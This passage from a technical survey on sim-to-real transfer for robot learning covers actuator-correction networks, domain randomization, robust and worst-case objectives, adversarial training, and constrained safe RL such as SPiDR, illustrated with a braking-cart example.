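The fitted simulator did about as well as its equations allowed. It slowed the simulated arm to the speeds seen on hardware but could not reproduce the gears' other effects. The supervised network captured the lag, but its predictions diverged over five-minute replays. Its labels came from the motor current, which does not reflect losses in the gears, so the result is weak evidence about how supervised networks would perform on robots that have torque sensors.

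With the whole robot free to move, the policy threw a 100 g ball about 20 m, slightly further than in simulation. Fey and colleagues suspect the simulated contact between ball and bucket caused the difference. The same robot pulled one cart 10 m against 113 N of friction, but moved another, which needed 230 N, only half a metre.

A better motor model also did not fix errors elsewhere in the simulator. Fey and colleagues show the arm breaking during a throw because the simulator did not model how much load its links could bear. During development, two links failed and a third bent slightly, and the team had to reinforce them. The same failure to model damage let the braking cart hit a wall without penalty.

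### Corrections for humanoids

A humanoid is harder, because its motors carry its weight through the feet and a correction learned in mid-air may not hold under load. ASAP, the method of Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, learns from motion with ground contact. The team first trained policies in simulation to imitate athletic movements from human videos, ran them on a real Unitree G1 humanoid and recorded the result with a motion-capture system. They replayed the recorded actions in the simulator, where the robot's motion drifted away from the recording, and trained a second policy by reinforcement learning to add a change Δa to each action so that the two stayed together. The corrected simulator is

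sₜ₊₁ = f_sim(sₜ, aₜ + Δa(sₜ, aₜ)).

If the simulated motors are too strong, the correction learns to weaken the leg commands, and a jump that worked only in simulation now fails there too. Gao and colleagues then freeze the correction and train the original policy further against it. They remove the correction when they deploy the policy on the robot, because its real motors are already weak. The method tracked movements more accurately than fitting the simulator's parameters, randomizing them, or using a model that corrected the state directly, in transfers between simulators and on the G1.

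ASAP's correction depends on the state of the whole body, so it can fit many kinds of error, but also quirks of the recorded movements. Outside those movements, a policy could exploit errors in the correction, as it could with any learned simulator. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) uses ensembles to address this problem. Its motor model learned from joint positions alone and enabled a real arm driven by air-powered artificial muscles to play table tennis.

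In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) kept the UAN's single-joint inputs but dropped the motion capture. The difficulty was setting the starting state of each replay. In their simulator, raising the robot by 2 mm halves the force on its feet, and tilting it by 2° changes the supporting moment by about 45%. If a replay starts with the wrong contact forces, the network learns to correct for the bad start instead of errors in the motor model. They therefore trained estimators in simulation to infer, from joint and body motion, how far the stance foot has to sink into the simulated ground to produce the right force. The estimators cannot be given the robot's height, because they would copy it, and the height that produces the right force in simulation differs from the real one.

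A second pair of experiments, between simulators, shows how much the estimate of the starting state matters. Policies survived 20 s in 49.8% of trials when a simpler estimator set the starting state, in 96.7% with the new estimator, and in 96.6 to 98.4% with the true values. Even when the starting states were known perfectly, the motor correction cut the error in joint position from 0.072 to 0.018 radians, so it did more than compensate for errors in the starting state.

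The training data were 6.5 minutes of real walking. Policies trained with the correction used 20% less torque when running on the real G1 and followed a commanded force with 43% less error. At a commanded 3 m/s, the uncorrected policy overheated the motors within seconds and triggered the robot's protection, while the corrected one ran at 3.13 m/s. The jumping results are the most relevant to exploits. Policies trained with and without the correction could both imitate a recorded jump, but after further training for height, the uncorrected policy failed on landing and the corrected one landed stably, even when pushed. Fey and colleagues say this is consistent with the policy exploiting the motor model, which is a fair reading, though they did not isolate the exploit. Only the uncorrected policies trained with randomized robot parameters, so the comparison favours correction even over randomization.

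The correction ignores motor temperature and coupling between joints. It also needs a robot that can already walk to collect the data. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) addresses the gap between simulator and robot on the hardware side, with a controller that makes the real joints follow a reference model.

### How accurate does a simulator need to be?

Fey and colleagues argue in both papers that better simulation removes exploits at their source. This follows from the algebra, because a policy can't exploit an error that no longer exists. In Zhou and colleagues' repaired contact engine, cans no longer flew out of baskets, which supports the same view. In *Small World Models*, Recht reports that every robotics graduate student he has spoken to says time spent on system identification makes robots perform far better. These students did the work themselves,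 but there was no control group.

In Antonova and Cruciani's robot arm experiments, a simple simulator that modelled delays beat a more detailed one that did not. Its friction model was crude, with 10% noise on the estimated values, yet policies still reached the target angle in 40% of tests when the friction was 250 to 500% off. The result supports concentrating effort on the parts of the simulator that matter to the task. The UAN papers also do this, with more data, by correcting the simulated motors and leaving the rest of the physics engine unchanged.

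*Too Much of a Good Thing* makes the stronger claim that accuracy can hamper learning. A policy explores by sending random target positions to the joints, and a joint controller turns the distance to the target into torque. The stiffness a joint needs grows with the robot's mass times its height, so with the fourth power of its size, while motor torque grows with the third power. A robot twice as large needs 16 times the stiffness but has only 8 times the torque, so the same random target takes up twice as large a share of its motors' maximum torque. With realistic settings, a heavy humanoid's motors spend early training at their limits and the policy learns slowly. The paper also describes lock-in, where a team that has calibrated one simulator can hardly switch to another because the fitted parameters don't carry over exactly.

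For the Apollo humanoid, the team first trained a policy in an idealized simulator with soft joints and no friction, delay or torque limits. A network learned to predict the robot's next pose in that simulator, and a new policy then learned to imitate those poses in a carefully calibrated simulator before being transferred to the robot. Because the final training stage still used the calibrated simulator, the case is evidence against calibrating too early but hardly any evidence against calibrating at all. It also covers only one robot and includes no comparison with training directly in the calibrated simulator.

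Recht complains that there is no theory of how much accuracy is enough. He cites a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model with a low sampling rate did as well as a more accurate one. In *Purposeful Predictions* (2026), he asks what "high fidelity" could mean and how anyone would validate it.

JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* uses an example from a textbook by Åström and Murray to show that how closely two machines match without a controller can be a poor guide to how closely they match with one. The first machine follows ẏ = −y + 100u, where ẏ is the rate at which the output y changes. The second is the same except for two extra lags of 0.025 s each, which are barely visible in a response that takes seconds. The third follows ẏ = y + 100u, so its output grows without limit if left alone. When a controller sets u = r − y, where r is the target, the first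 and third machines become ẏ = −101y + 100r and ẏ = −99y + 100r, which are nearly identical and settle within about 0.05 s. The second oscillates ever more widely, but it also settles if the controller instead sets u = 0.8(r − y).

Whether an omitted lag of 0.025 s is harmless therefore depends on how hard the controller pushes. In reinforcement learning, the engineer builds the simulator before training the controller, and a reward for speed tends to favour controllers that push hard. An engineer who has calibrated the simulator on gentle motion has to repeat step 4 with the trained policy's motion, starting at low speed.

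## Training one policy for many possible dynamics

Calibration narrows the possible values of a parameter but rarely leaves only one. An engineer may know the brake delay to within a few hundredths of a second and still not know which floor the cart will run on tomorrow. Engineers usually handle this by training one policy in many simulators with different parameter values. During training, a rule combines the policy's returns across the simulators into one score, and the choice of rule determines how fast the cart drives.

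### Average, worst fraction and worst case

Domain randomization maximizes the average return over a probability distribution p of the parameters,

max_π E_{φ∼p}[ J(π, φ) ],

where J(π, φ) is the return of policy π in the simulator with parameters φ. A good average can hide a failure in a rare simulator. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance, averages over only the worst fraction ε of the simulators:

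max_π E[ J(π, φ) | J(π, φ) ≤ q_ε(π) ].

Here q_ε(π) is the return that the policy stays at or below in a fraction ε of the simulators. With ε = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as ε shrinks it approaches the worst case. The robust MDP uses the worst case itself. It needs no probabilities, only an uncertainty set U of parameter values that the designer considers possible:

max_π min_{φ∈U} J(π, φ).

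Suppose one floor in ten is slippery and the rest are split evenly between the other two kinds. As before, the cart's return is its speed at the mark if it stops in time and zero if it overruns.

| Speed at the mark | Average | Worst half | Worst tenth | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.43 m/s | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| 4.85 m/s | 4.37 | 3.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.94 m/s | 2.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Optimising the average gives 4.85 m/s, the same speed as the nominal design, which trains on μ = 0.6 alone. At that speed the cart overruns on every slippery floor. The worst-case design drives 29% slower, at 3.43 m/s, even on the nine floors in ten where 4.85 m/s would be safe. CVaR switches from the faster speed to the slower one when ε drops below about 0.34. If the three floors are equally likely, even the average gives 3.43 m/s, so the objectives give different speeds here only because the dangerous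 floor is rare.

The worst-case objective avoids Recht's question of where a probability distribution for friction would come from, but it lets a single extreme value determine the whole design. The safe speed is proportional to the square root of the lowest friction in the set, so adding a floor with μ = 0.15 to the set slows the cart by another 29%, to 2.43 m/s, even if no building has such a floor.

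### The robust Bellman equation

Optimizing the worst case looks awkward, because the worst φ depends on the policy and training keeps changing the policy. Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui published a way round this in 2005. It modifies the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of a state as the best achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The robust version assumes that every action leads to the least favourable outcome in a set:

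V(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ min_{T∈U(s,a)} Σ_{s′} T(s′) V(s′) ].

U(s, a) contains every probability distribution over next states that the designer considers possible after action a in state s. A program can compute V by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to every state. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in an ordinary MDP. The only extra work is computing the inner minimum, which for common choices of U(s, a) is a small optimization problem over one distribution.

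The problem splits into one small minimization per state and action only if the set of possible dynamics is rectangular, meaning that the choice of a distribution for one state and action does not restrict the choice for any other. Friction breaks this condition because a floor that is slippery in one spot is also slippery in the next. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that the problem is NP-hard in general without rectangularity. Designers therefore often enlarge the set until it is rectangular, which makes the solution too pessimistic.

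Suppose the cart passes two marks in the same building, where the floor has the same grip at both. After the first it must stop within 2 m, and after the second it must slide at least 2 m to reach a charging dock. It arrives at both at 4.85 m/s. On the slippery floor it fails only at the first mark, on the floor with the best grip only at the second, and on the middle floor at neither, so the true worst case is one failure. A rectangular set lets the floor be slippery at the first mark and grippy at the second, so the robust Bellman equation gives a worst case of two failures. The rectangular model also gives the cart no reason to remember the first stop, because the first slide carries no information about the second. On a real floor, the cart could use the first slide to estimate the grip at the second mark.

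Goyal and Grand-Clément showed in 2023 that the problem also stays tractable under a weaker condition, in which all the transitions depend on a few shared factors that vary independently of one another. Most robot training optimizes average performance across the possible dynamics instead of the worst case.

### Choosing what to vary

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey added noise to simulators for this purpose as early as 1995, when they evolved robot controllers. Sadeghi and Levine later trained a drone to fly by camera using only synthetic images with highly varied rendering, and in 2018 Peng and colleagues varied the simulated physics to teach a robot arm to push objects. OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn objects in its fingers entirely in randomized simulators. Aljalbout and colleagues also list four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing as successes.

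Published accounts often give the final ranges without the work that led to them. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, describe that work for a robot arm. With the training loop added, the procedure is:

1. Measure what can be measured, fit the arm's own parameters to recorded motion, and look up typical values for the rest.
2. Guess a range for each uncertain parameter.
3. Run a simple hand-written controller several times on the real arm and in the randomized simulators. Adjust the ranges until the simulated paths vary about as much as the real ones.
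4. Train the policy. Draw new parameter values at the start of each episode, keep them until it ends, and update the policy on the returns from all the simulators.
5. Try the policy on the real arm, adjust the ranges and train again.

Valassakis and colleagues had to set 31 to 67 parameters, depending on the task, and allowed themselves at most two rounds of step 5. The tuning still took several days. The effect of each parameter depended on all the others, and some combinations made the simulator misbehave so badly that learning suffered.

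The distribution over a parameter's range matters as well as the range's width. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies the stiffness and damping of a robot's joints during training by a factor drawn uniformly between 0.3 and 3. About three quarters of these draws are above 1, so most of the simulated joints are stiffer than the default. Valassakis and colleagues draw their factors on a logarithmic scale, which would split the same range almost evenly between softer and stiffer joints.

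Drawing each parameter separately can also produce simulated carts that contradict the measurements. In the calibration example, μ = 0.24 with a brake delay of 0.05 s fit the cart's stops about as well as μ = 0.30 with a delay of 0.20 s. Independent draws from these ranges will sometimes combine μ = 0.24 with a 0.20 s delay. That cart needs 3.2 m to stop from 3.43 m/s, whereas the real one needed 2.69 m. The policy then slows down for a cart that the data have already ruled out. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that strongly inconsistent combinations can teach a policy the wrong lessons, and advises identifying the important dynamics first and randomizing only the remaining uncertainty.

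### How wide the ranges should be

A cart trained with μ between 0.5 and 0.7 learns to arrive at 4.43 m/s if it never overruns in training. At that speed, it slides 3.3 m on the slippery floor. A range that is too wide makes the cart needlessly slow and can also prevent learning. Da and colleagues report that heavily randomizing many features at once can make training diverge.

One remedy is a curriculum, which starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the policy improves. OpenAI used an automatic version in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Training starts with a single simulator and regularly tests the policy with one parameter at the edge of its range. The range grows if the policy does well there and shrinks if it does badly. This saves much hand tuning, but the performance threshold then determines the range. Suppose the rule extends the cart's friction range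 downwards as long as the cart can still score 4 at the edge. The range stops at μ = 0.41, where the highest safe speed is 4 m/s, and never reaches the slippery floor at 0.3, so someone still has to compare the final range with measurements from real floors.

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) measured how the width of the randomized ranges affects transfer on 18 simulated control tasks with three learning algorithms. Their narrowest setting varied body mass by up to 15% either way, and their widest varied it from half to 1.8 times the normal value. Friction, damping, motor strength and limb length varied too. They tested the policies in simulators whose parameters lay outside the narrow ranges, for example with masses 15 to 30% off. The two widest settings covered these test conditions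 but did not consistently beat the narrower ones. On a task where a robot finger spins an object, narrow randomization did well even though it covered none of the test conditions. They reported transfer only for the best training run in each setting, so the results may understate how often training fails.

*Too Much of a Good Thing* goes further, arguing that excessive randomization made policies so conservative that engineers have largely replaced it with careful system identification. That may describe large humanoids, but *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) provides a counterexample. A policy trained without randomization or noise survived about as well in its own simulator as the randomized policies did in theirs, at an average of 2.6 m/s. On the real bicycle, it vibrated strongly and fell at once. The comparison removed sensor noise and physical variation together,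 so it doesn't separate their effects.

### Why the average can come close to the optimum

A policy that has to work in every simulator might be expected to be mediocre in each of them. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proved that under certain conditions it isn't. In their model there are M simulators, and each episode takes place in one of them, drawn with equal probability. The policy may use everything that has happened so far in the episode. The real machine matches one of the M simulators, but nobody knows which. The gap is the best return achievable on the real machine minus the return of the policy with the best average. For an episode of H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, the gap could be as large as H. Chen and colleagues show that, apart from a logarithmic factor, it is at most of the order of

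D · √(M³H).

D is an upper limit on the average number of steps that a policy aiming for a given state needs to reach it, from any other state and in any of the simulators. An episode 100 times as long allows only about ten times the loss, so the loss per step becomes negligible in long episodes. If every two simulators differ clearly in at least one state and action, the loss grows only as a power of the logarithm of the episode length H.

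The proof compares the trained policy with a simpler strategy that explores until it has learned enough about the machine, then acts on what it learned. Suppose this strategy loses at most C in each of the M simulators, so its average loss is also at most C. The trained policy has the lowest average loss, so its average is at most C too. Because losses are never negative, its loss in any one simulator is at most M · C.

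All of this depends on the policy having memory. Suppose the cart makes 100 stops on the same floor, and the three floors are again equally likely. A cart with memory makes the first stop at 3.43 m/s, measures the slide, and then uses the right speed for that floor. It loses an average of 1.31 m/s on the first stop and nothing afterwards. A cart without memory has to use 3.43 m/s every time, so it loses an average of 1.31 m/s on every stop.

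However, the theorem holds only if the real machine is in the set of simulators, so it does not apply when they all omit the brake delay. The limit D also excludes irreversible accidents, such as a cart falling off a loading ramp, because the cart cannot get back to where it was. Chen and colleagues prove that without such a limit the gap can grow in proportion to H. The theorem therefore gives no assurance in the cases that matter most for safety. When parameters vary continuously, the bound also holds only if returns change smoothly with the parameters near the real machine, and it is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one. Doubling the width of ten independent ranges makes that probability about a thousand times smaller, which is a theoretical reason not to widen ranges carelessly.

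In Valassakis and colleagues' tests on a real arm, a policy trained with randomized parameters reached a target position in 62% of trials without memory and 14% with memory. They suggest that their episodes, which lasted 6 to 8 seconds with ten decisions per second, were too short for the policy to learn anything useful about the dynamics. That would fit the theorem, which gives only a weak guarantee for short episodes, but they also say that more tuning might have helped. Some methods estimate the hidden parameters explicitly instead of relying on the policy's memory.

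### Training on the worst runs

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) uses CVaR as a training objective. Each round draws N sets of simulator parameters, runs the policy once with each, and updates the policy using only the runs whose returns are in the lowest fraction ε. With ε = 0.1, nine runs in ten are discarded. Starting with ε = 0.1 made learning unstable, probably because a policy that trains only on its failures has little chance to discover what works. *EPOpt* therefore starts with ε = 1, which keeps every run, and lowers it after a few rounds. Because the method selects individual runs rather than simulators, some of the runs it keeps may come from an unlucky start in an easy simulator.

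They tested EPOpt on a simulated one-legged hopper. Policies trained with a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 became unstable when the mass changed even slightly. EPOpt, trained on masses spread around 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, succeeded at almost every mass tested, with hardly any loss in performance compared with the single-mass policies. When robustness sacrifices so little performance, the choice between optimizing for the average and the worst case matters little. It matters more for the cart, because every floor has its own best speed and a wrong guess in one direction makes the cart overrun.

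### Training against an adversary

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. Their method, RARL, adds a second policy, the adversary, which pushes on chosen points of the simulated robot, such as its feet. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's reward, so training seeks

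max_π min_ν E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ) ],

where ν is the adversary's policy and oₜ the force it applies. Training alternates. It improves the robot's policy for some rounds while the adversary stays fixed, then improves the adversary while the robot's policy stays fixed, and repeats. If the adversary never changed, the robot could learn to handle just that one pattern of pushes.

Suppose the cart weighs 20 kg and trains on the middle floor, where its brakes supply 118 N. If the adversary may push it forwards with up to 59 N, a full push makes the cart slow down exactly as it would on the slippery floor, so it learns to arrive at 3.43 m/s without ever training on that floor. The limit on the force plays the same role as ε in CVaR or the size of U in a robust MDP. If the limit is 118 N, the adversary can keep the cart rolling forever, so no policy earns anything.

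*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) writes the game as a Bellman equation like that of the robust MDP, except that the minimum is over the adversary's actions instead of transition probabilities. The forces available in a state determine a set of possible next states, and the adversary can choose a new force at every step. RARL therefore approximately solves a robust MDP with a rectangular set, and its policies can be too pessimistic for the same reason. The adversary can act against the cart in one direction at the first mark and in the other direction at the second, which a constant friction coefficient could never do.

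Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated robots, training 50 policies per task with different random starts. On four of the tasks, RARL's policies had higher and less variable returns than a standard algorithm's, even without any disturbance. The fifth task was easy for both. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can learn faster than the robot, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. It therefore scores the adversary by the ratio of the penalty it causes to the squared size of its disturbances, so that the adversary doesn't benefit from simply making them larger. In a simulated driving test, *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that RARL earned about the same reward as ordinary training when a new adversary attacked the finished policy. A version in which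 the adversary's reward was not simply the opposite of the car's had no failures.

### Average-case and worst-case training compared

For the *RobustRLlib* benchmark, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the theorem, trained 14 robust and 6 standard methods on the same simulated tasks and tested them under 220 altered conditions. On a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference returns for each task, the robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew.

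Among methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, domain randomization did best when the dynamics changed and when commands arrived late, ahead of RARL. In the walking tasks, its training varied the physical parameters by only 10% either way. The comparison favours randomization somewhat, because the winning version was built on SAC, which reuses old experience, while RARL was built on other algorithms that generally did worse on those tasks. A method whose adversary disturbs the sensor readings instead of pushing the robot did best when observations or actions changed, but it trained for about 5 million steps, against 1 million for the randomized SAC. The benchmark is therefore reasonable evidence that plain randomization is hard to beat when the simulator's physics is wrong, and weaker evidence against worst-case training itself.

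The benchmark's implementation of RARL also shows that an adversary must be used carefully. In the car-racing task, the robot trains for 40,000 steps before the adversary starts, and the adversary's force is zero a quarter of the time.

Combined changes were much harder than single ones. When physics, sensing and timing all changed at once, even the strongest methods fell below half of their normal score. In the walking task, delay alone removed about two thirds of the score. High returns did not guarantee safety. In a simulated drawer-opening task, the randomized policy scored 99.6%, but in every episode it exceeded the limit on joint positions, which training has to impose separately.

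These comparisons are all in simulation. Training on the worst fraction has also been tested on hardware, for example in Muratore and colleagues' trials of EPOpt on two table-top machines.

### Errors that nobody thought to vary

The main objection to domain randomization is that it covers only errors the designer can turn into parameters. Varying the friction does not cover a brake delay that the simulator leaves out, and randomized training did not cover the gear effects in Fey and colleagues' throwing arm.

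The usual reply is that adding forces and noise in training can also cover errors nobody modelled. The cart that trained against a 59 N push arrives at 3.43 m/s. With an unmodelled 0.2 s brake delay, it stops after 1.69 m on the middle floor, well within the limit, but it overruns on the slippery floor.

Valassakis and colleagues tested the reply on a real arm with random forces. They drew new forces at every time step and applied them to the robot and the objects it moved. For each task, this required setting 7 to 13 ranges, which took a few hours. The table gives the real-arm results for policies without memory. Each entry is based on 21 trials for reaching and pushing, and 7 for sliding, where the arm tilts a plate to slide an object to a goal.

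| Training | Reached the target | Pushed the object to its goal | Slid the object to its goal | Object fell off the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed simulator | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Randomized parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |
| Random forces and sensor noise | 71% | 38% | 0% | 14% |

The policies trained in the fixed simulator had succeeded in every simulated trial of all three tasks. Random forces did at least as well as randomized parameters on every measure except falls. The results show that much of the benefit of randomization is possible without modeling what is wrong with the simulator, but there were too few trials and too little tuning was allowed to establish that forces are better in general.

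Random forces that change at every step represent some errors poorly. If the cart on the middle floor receives a random push of up to 59 N in either direction 50 times a second, the pushes largely cancel. From 4.85 m/s, they typically change its stopping distance by about 10 cm, whereas the slippery floor adds 2 m. A push drawn once and held for the whole stop would cover the effect of the slippery floor, as the adversary's push does. The designer therefore still has to consider how errors behave over time, even without knowing their cause.

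Training on one kind of disturbance sometimes helps with another because it teaches a general habit. Zhou and colleagues found that their language-model agents tolerated tool failures unexpectedly well, which they attribute to the agents having learned to retry when something looked wrong. A machine that cannot retry a failed stop needs a different habit, such as leaving a safety margin. In the sliding task, the policy trained with randomized parameters never dropped the object but never delivered it either. The policy trained with random forces delivered it in one of seven trials and dropped it in four.

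## Building safety limits into training

If the reward penalizes drops, a robot arm that often delivers objects and often drops them can earn the same return as one that does neither. Constrained training distinguishes between the two because it also requires the expected cost C(π), here the average number of drops per episode, to stay within a budget B.

### A price that training adjusts

Most methods start from the Lagrangian, which turns the budget into a price κ for each unit of cost. Training maximizes

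J(π) − κ (C(π) − B)

and corrects the price after every policy update:

κ ← max(0, κ + η (C(π) − B)),

where η is a step size. The price, known as the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the cost exceeds the budget. While the cost is below the budget, the price falls, but never below zero.

Suppose the braking cart chooses among its three speeds, earns its speed as reward, and has a budget of 0.1 overruns per approach on three equally likely floors. With penalty weight κ = 0 and step size η = 1, it starts at 5.94 m/s and overruns on two of the three floors, so each update raises κ by 0.57. After six updates κ has passed 3.27, and 4.85 m/s becomes the better choice. Four more updates take κ past 4.26, and the cart slows to 3.43 m/s. It no longer overruns, so κ falls by 0.1 per update and the cart soon speeds up again. It keeps alternating between these two speeds, spending 30% of the updates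 at 4.85 m/s, and so averages exactly 0.1 overruns per approach. If training stops while the cart is at 4.85 m/s, the final policy overruns a third of the time.

A fixed penalty in the reward can also limit overruns, but the right penalty depends on the floors and on the reward for speed. With a penalty of 5 per overrun, the cart drives at 3.43 m/s. If only one floor in ten is slippery, driving at 4.85 m/s adds 0.5 in penalties but gains 1.42 in speed, so the same penalty permits overruns. If the reward for speed doubles, the cart goes back to 5.94 m/s on the original floors. A budget of 0.05 would hold it to 3.43 m/s in all three situations, because a budget limits overruns directly and training adjusts the penalty to meet it.

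Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, applies the limit to each update instead. It uses runs of the current policy to estimate how a small change in the network would alter return and cost. It picks the change with the largest estimated gain in return that keeps the estimated cost within the budget and the new action probabilities close to the old ones. If no such change exists, it takes a step that only reduces cost. The new policy has to stay close to the old one because the estimates come from states the old policy visited. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one update can exceed the budget, and the bound is tighter for smaller updates. CRPO, from 2021, is simpler. It takes a step that lowers cost when the estimated cost is over budget and a step that raises return otherwise.

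### Limits that hold only in simulation

All three methods average the cost over the simulators, so with a budget of 0.35 they accept the cart that overruns every time on the slippery floor. Missing physics can also make the simulated cost too low. If the simulators leave out the 0.2 s brake delay, a speed of 3.43 m/s has a simulated cost of 0 but a real cost of 0.33.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small simulator error is enough to break a safety limit. A robot chooses once between two actions and then stays forever in one of two states. One state yields a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step, and the other yields neither. Suppose that in every simulator the first action leads to the costly state with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5, but both probabilities are 0.1 higher in reality. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the costly state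 has a total discounted cost of 9. If the cost budget is 5.4, training chooses the first action because it has the higher reward and its expected cost in simulation is within the budget. Its real expected cost is 6.3, while the second action would have met the budget at 5.4. Changing how often each simulator appears in training makes no difference because they all share the error.

### SPiDR: charging the policy for uncertainty

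SPiDR stands for Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization. It starts from an upper bound on the real cost of a policy:

C_real(π) ≤ E_φ[ C(π, φ) ] + (γL / (1 − γ)) · E[ W(T_φ, T)(s, a) ].

The first term is the average simulated cost. In the second term, W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the simulator's predicted next states must be shifted to match the real ones. L is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state. The average in the second term is over the simulators and the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in them.

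The bound comes from comparing one step in the simulator with one step in reality from the same state, with the real dynamics followed after both. The expected future costs differ by at most L·W, and adding up these differences over a discounted run gives the factor γ/(1 − γ). The simulation lemma is derived in a similar way, but it measures error by total variation, which is at its maximum even when a noise-free simulator predicts a speed only 0.003 m/s too low. The Wasserstein distance W for that error is 0.003.

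The second term is an average over steps, so training can charge it step by step as part of the cost. The obstacle is that nobody knows L, or W, which depends on the real dynamics. SPiDR uses the disagreement among simulators in their place. It predicts the next state with n simulators and adds up the variance of the predictions over the components j of the state:

v(s, a) = Σⱼ Var(s′₁ⱼ, …, s′ₙⱼ), c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a).

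MOPO subtracts disagreement between learned networks from the reward in much the same way. SPiDR's simulators are physics engines with different parameters, and the penalty goes into the cost. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw N simulators at random, as in domain randomization, and draw n further simulators for each of them.
2. Run the policy in each of the N simulators.
3. At every step, feed the current state and action to the n further simulators as well, and compute v from their predictions.
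4. Record the reward and the penalized cost c̃, and continue from the next state that the run's own simulator produced.
5. Pass the recorded runs to any constrained training method, with the original budget.

The cart loses 0.06, 0.12 or 0.18 m/s in each 0.02 s of braking, depending on which of the three floors it is on, so v is about 0.0023 per step. Averaged over the floors, a stop from 4.85 m/s takes 50 steps and adds 0.12λ to the cost, while a stop from 3.43 m/s takes 36 steps and adds 0.08λ. With λ = 1, the penalized cost of the faster speed is 0.45, which exceeds the budget of 0.35, so training settles on 3.43 m/s. With λ below 0.14, the faster speed would stay within the budget.

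### What the guarantee assumes

As and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the budget in simulation, under a large enough penalty, also stays within it in reality. One condition is that expected future cost changes smoothly with the state. The simplest version of the cart example violates this condition. On the slippery floor, a speed of 3.43 m/s costs nothing and 3.44 m/s costs 1, so no finite Lipschitz constant L exists. Random variation in the braking would smooth out the jump.

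The other main condition is that λv really covers the distance to reality. A second theorem supports this. With high probability,

max W ≤ C₁ v + C₂ ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n,

where ε limits how far the real dynamics, and each simulator, may lie from the average of the simulators. A larger ensemble shrinks the last two terms, but not the one with ε. The theorem also requires the predictions to differ by some minimum amount everywhere. It measures ε by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if reality produces a next state that the simulators consider impossible.

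The brake delay can break both requirements. For 0.2 s the real cart loses no speed, which none of the simulators predicts. If the engineer knows the friction exactly, all the simulators agree, so v and the penalty are zero whatever the value of λ. The penalty depends on disagreement among the simulators, so it cannot correct for an error that all of them share. Training then sends the cart in at 3.43 m/s, and it overruns by 0.69 m.

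The theorems don't give a value for λ either. As and colleagues choose a range in which the penalty is about as large as the cost, start with the largest value on the real machine, and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the first value is large enough, the first deployment is safe, and the later trials only recover performance. Choosing that first value requires prior knowledge of how accurate the simulator is.

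Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and not to the particular policy about to run on a particular machine. Their test uses recordings of an older policy that already runs safely on that machine. It weights each recorded cost by how much more or less likely the new policy was than the old one to take the recorded actions, and it approves the new policy if an upper confidence bound on the weighted average is within the budget. A poor simulator makes the test need more data but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The old policy must have some chance of taking any action the new one might take, because recordings of a cart that always arrives at 3.43 m/s contain no evidence about arriving at 4.85 m/s.

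### The race car and the Go1

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal among obstacles, and on a Unitree Go1 four-legged robot, which had to follow commands for speed and direction. To score unsafe behavior, they added the car's kinetic energy at the moment it hit an obstacle, and 1 if it left the arena. For the robot, they added 1 for every step with a joint in the outer quarter of its range. They trained five policies per method with different random seeds and ran each one five times on the car or ten times on the robot.

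Plain domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR stayed within it. On the car, SPiDR also earned the higher return, because its slower policies did not overshoot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward in the transfer from simulation, and SPiDR also met the limit with a second learning algorithm.

They also compared SPiDR with RAMU, a method by Queeney and Benosman that trains in one simulator and makes the estimates of future reward and cost pessimistic by giving bad outcomes extra weight. On the Go1, RAMU's policies followed the commands in 12% of trials (standard error 4.8 points) and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial. As and colleagues suspect that RAMU's policies fell mainly because they were trained on only one simulated robot, whereas SPiDR's were trained on many. They did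 not test RAMU with domain randomization added, so the 12% is weak evidence against pessimistic value estimates. In simulation, RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on four standard control tasks.

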